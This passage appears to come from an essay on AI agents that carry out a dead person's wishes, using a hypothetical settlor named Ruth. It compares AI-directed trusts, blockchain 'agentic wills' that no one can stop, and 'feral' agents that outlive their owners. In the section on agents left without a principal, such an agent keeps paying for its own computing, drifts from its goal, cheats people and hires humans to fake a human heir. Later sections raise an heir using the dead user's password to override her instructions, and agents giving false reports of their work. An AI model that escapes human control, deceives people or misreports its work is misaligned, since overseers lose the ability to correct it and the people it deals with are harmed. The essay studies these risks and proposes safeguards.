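| Shared power | Makes decisions together with human co-trustees | The co-trustees, if decisions need their agreement |
| Main decision-maker | Directs the company that acts as trustee | The company's manager, if the agreement leaves room to refuse |

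Murphy describes the manager as a safeguard against the AI's errors, but this conflicts with the manager's duty to follow the AI's directions. Suppose the AI tells the manager to stop the allowance because Ruth's grandson has rented a flat near his work. A manager who must obey cannot protect him if the AI has misjudged what Ruth wanted. If the manager can refuse whenever a decision seems wrong, the manager is really making the decisions. The agreement could settle this by listing grounds for refusal, such as a factual mistake or a direction that contradicts Ruth's written terms. The manager would then catch some errors but would still have to carry out a harsh decision that fell outside those grounds.

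Murphy uses the Buck and Pulitzer trusts to show the idea's appeal. The courts had to work out what the settlors would have wanted, whereas trustees with a trained AI could ask it. But models do not predict a particular person's answers very accurately, especially on subjects the person never discussed. Beryl Buck's letters might have shown how much she cared about Marin County, but not what she would do with a fortune more than thirty times larger. Her answers to hypothetical questions, such as what should happen if the oil stock soared, would have been more useful, but a trustee could have read them without AI.

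The settlor also faces risks. If the AI gives the settlor too much continuing control, the trust may lose its tax advantages or its protection from creditors. Murphy also warns that the training data could become evidence in a dispute. This matters especially for Ruth, because he suggests journals as training material. If she trained the AI on her diaries, much of their content would remain in the system after the notebooks were burned, and relatives might get at it by asking questions.

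### The agentic will

Murphy's proposal keeps a human involved, though with little freedom, while Hu and Long imagine an agent that needs no human trustee. In their design, a person signs an agentic will, which starts an AI agent after the person dies. The agent runs on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain so that no single owner can change it or switch it off. Hu and Long have never activated such an agent, and visitors to their website only draft wills and watch simulations.

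The design works roughly as follows:

1. An AI interviewer asks the author what the agent may say and to whom, what it may spend, what it must never do and what may end it. It returns to contradictions, as when someone forbids the agent to have money but gives it duties that cost money.
2. The author tests the agent in a simulation, for example with a grieving relative or an impostor, and can revise the will over weeks.
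3. After the author dies, anyone can report the death by putting down a deposit. Official registries, witnesses chosen in the will and the author's long silence all count as evidence.
4. Other people have a period in which to object, which is shorter when the evidence is stronger. Any authenticated sign of life from the author cancels the report, and whoever made it loses the deposit.
5. If the report stands, nobody can change the will any more, and the agent receives the author's money.
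6. The agent then acts until it runs out of money or someone ends it in a way the author agreed to, such as a court's confirmation or a vote of descendants.

Hu and Long admit that proof of death is a weak point. A living person can prove they are alive with one digital signature, but only others can testify that someone has died, and witnesses can lie and records can be wrong. If Ruth disappeared on a long journey and lost the password that proves who she is, the agent could eventually burn her diaries while she was still alive. Guardians can suspend the process for someone who is incapacitated, but that would help Ruth only if they knew where she was. Hu and Long also warn that releasing money when someone dies gives people a reason to cause the death. Ordinary inheritances create the same danger, though a human executor might become suspicious.

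The agent is supposed to spend no more than its funds earn. Suppose Ruth leaves it $100,000, which earns 3 per cent a year, and computing costs $500 a year. The scholarship would then be worth $2,500 a year. In bad years the agent would cut back in stages, first to memorial duties, then to preserving its records and finally to dormancy. It could therefore stop paying students while still paying to preserve itself. As the agent's author, Ruth defines these stages, so she should specify that the students come first.

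### What early participants asked for

Hu and Long report four early observations but do not give a sample size. They deliberately recruited people from several religious backgrounds, so the observations cannot show how common any of these wishes are.

One participant wanted the agent to maintain their social media photos forever and retouch any bad ones. Another, from a Chinese ancestor-worship background, wanted it to bless their grandchildren at the annual tomb-sweeping festival, and imagined the grandchildren sending it cryptocurrency as an offering. Some Buddhist participants wanted it to give to charity forever so that their future incarnations would benefit from the merit. Christian participants wanted the agent to talk about them without impersonating them. One asked whether it could still count as their own atonement if the agent kept repaying people they had wronged.

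The wish about the photos is an unobserved wish about the participant's own life, so anyone who accepts Parfit's restriction could think that the retouching benefits the participant, although it does little for anyone else. The repayments would benefit living people whatever happens to the participant's soul. Nearly all these instructions have no natural end, and the interview would be a good time to ask whether the person wants that. The interviewer does ask how long the agent should act, but Hu and Long do not report how often people choose a limit.

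### An executor that cannot disobey

The agentic will is meant to protect people from executors who ignore their wishes. Once it was running, no relative, court or company could rewrite it. Hu and Long acknowledge that an agent that cannot disobey would keep following an instruction that had begun to hurt people. Human executors sometimes prevent a loss by disobeying, as Max Brod did, and trustees and judges adapt old instructions to new conditions.

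American trust law does not let settlors create this situation through the wording of a trust, because courts keep their powers to change a trust whatever the settlor writes. An agentic will that worked as designed would create it through engineering instead. A judge might decide that Ruth's condition was wrecking her grandson's marriage and order the payments to continue, but there would be no trustee to obey the order. The judge could still give orders to people who dealt with the agent, but not to the agent itself.

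Ruth could reduce the danger by allowing a court to end the agent. She should also let someone correct the terms while the agent continues, because termination is too crude a remedy for a scholarship whose only fault is that it pays for an outdated course. Whoever can end the agent should not receive the remaining money, because heirs who stood to inherit it would have a reason to vote for termination.

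*The Making of Digital Ghosts* (Spitale and Germani, 2025) recommends almost the opposite design. It discusses AI simulations of dead people, most of which talk to mourners rather than carry out instructions. It recommends that the person authorize the simulation while alive, and that heirs or executors be able to revise, pause or permanently retire it. The simulation should preserve what the person left behind and take very little initiative. Under these rules, an agent could not invent new conditions for Ruth's grandson, and her family could stop it if it did harm.

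Family control would work poorly for the diaries, however. Ruth's relatives are the people most likely to want to read them, and she may have chosen software because she did not trust her family to burn them. An executor that cannot disobey would also do little damage here, since nobody's livelihood depends on the diaries. The case for outside control is much stronger for the allowance and the scholarship, which affect people for decades. Ruth could give the agent a fixed instruction for the diaries and let independent trustees revise the other two.

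### Agents left without a principal

An agent may also keep running because nobody planned for its principal's death. In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, another work of speculative design, Hu and Fangting (2026) imagine an agent set up on a blockchain to earn money by trading. After its owner dies, it keeps running because it can still pay for its own computing. If it runs out of money, it freezes, but anyone can revive it by adding more, even decades later.

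Hu and Fangting call such agents feral, after domestic animals that have gone wild. A living owner can notice when an agent's behaviour changes and correct it. After the owner dies, the agent might switch to newer models, learn from whoever it deals with and gradually stop pursuing the goal its owner gave it. If it started cheating people, they would have nobody to sue. The technical basis for this already exists in Spore.fun, an experiment that has run AI agents with their own cryptocurrency wallets and the ability to create successors since 2024. The experiment does not show that many agents will outlive their owners and turn harmful.

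As a remedy, Hu and Fangting wrote a fictional technical standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir. If the heir does not come forward after the owner's death, a community of verified people elects someone to take charge of the agent. Hu and Fangting then looked for ways to defeat their own rule. Criminals might bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead and take over the agent. An agent might hire people to pass identity checks for it, creating a fake human heir that it controls. Each stricter check could be attacked in a new way, and the exercise ended without a solution.

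Botao Amber Hu is an author of both designs, but they conflict. An agentic will is meant to be beyond anyone's control, while the inheritance standard requires that a living person always be in charge. This is partly because an agentic will contains instructions for the time after death and a trading agent has none. But Ruth's agent will also face situations that her instructions do not cover, so it too needs someone to take over from her. She should name a person who can supervise it, and a second in case the first dies.

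### Company rules and password holders

Ruth is much more likely to use an agent that runs on a company's servers than one on a blockchain. The company could close her account when she died, change the model or go out of business. Desai and Riedl expect companies to state in their terms of service that they don't guarantee an AI agent will work perfectly, as they do for other software. Those terms would be little help to Ruth's family if the agent sent the scholarship money to the wrong college.

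The developer's rules for how its models treat users also matter. A general rule to follow the user's instructions does not settle what the agent should do if Ruth dies and her grandson logs in with her password. He could tell the agent to ignore the condition on his allowance, and the agent might conclude that Ruth had changed her mind. A rule for dead principals would have to specify which of her instructions remain in force, how an executor can prove their authority and what the agent should do until one appears. The safest default is for the agent to stop spending once it has good evidence of her death, preserve her instructions and wait for someone with legal authority. Ruth should check the developer's rules before she relies on the agent.

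### Checking what the agent says it did

A supervisor is useful only if the agent's reports are true. Kolt expects AI agents to have information that their principals lack, which leaves the principals vulnerable. Brown tells trustees to check what AI systems produce, because the systems sometimes make things up. A living principal may notice a false report when the promised result never appears, but Ruth will see no results.

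A supervisor can check payments without relying on the agent's word. The bank can show that the money left the account, and the college can confirm that a student received it. While Ruth is alive, her brother's payments need a similar check by someone who has agreed not to tell her what they find.

The diaries are harder because software cannot burn them itself. The agent would have to hire someone to collect and burn the notebooks, and that person might read them first or keep them to sell. Hu and Long's design would withhold payment until someone confirmed that the job was done, and it can prove which program the agent was running, but neither feature would show whether the right notebooks were burned. Ruth could seal the diaries in a numbered box, tell the agent where it is, and name two people with nothing to gain from the contents to watch it burn unopened.
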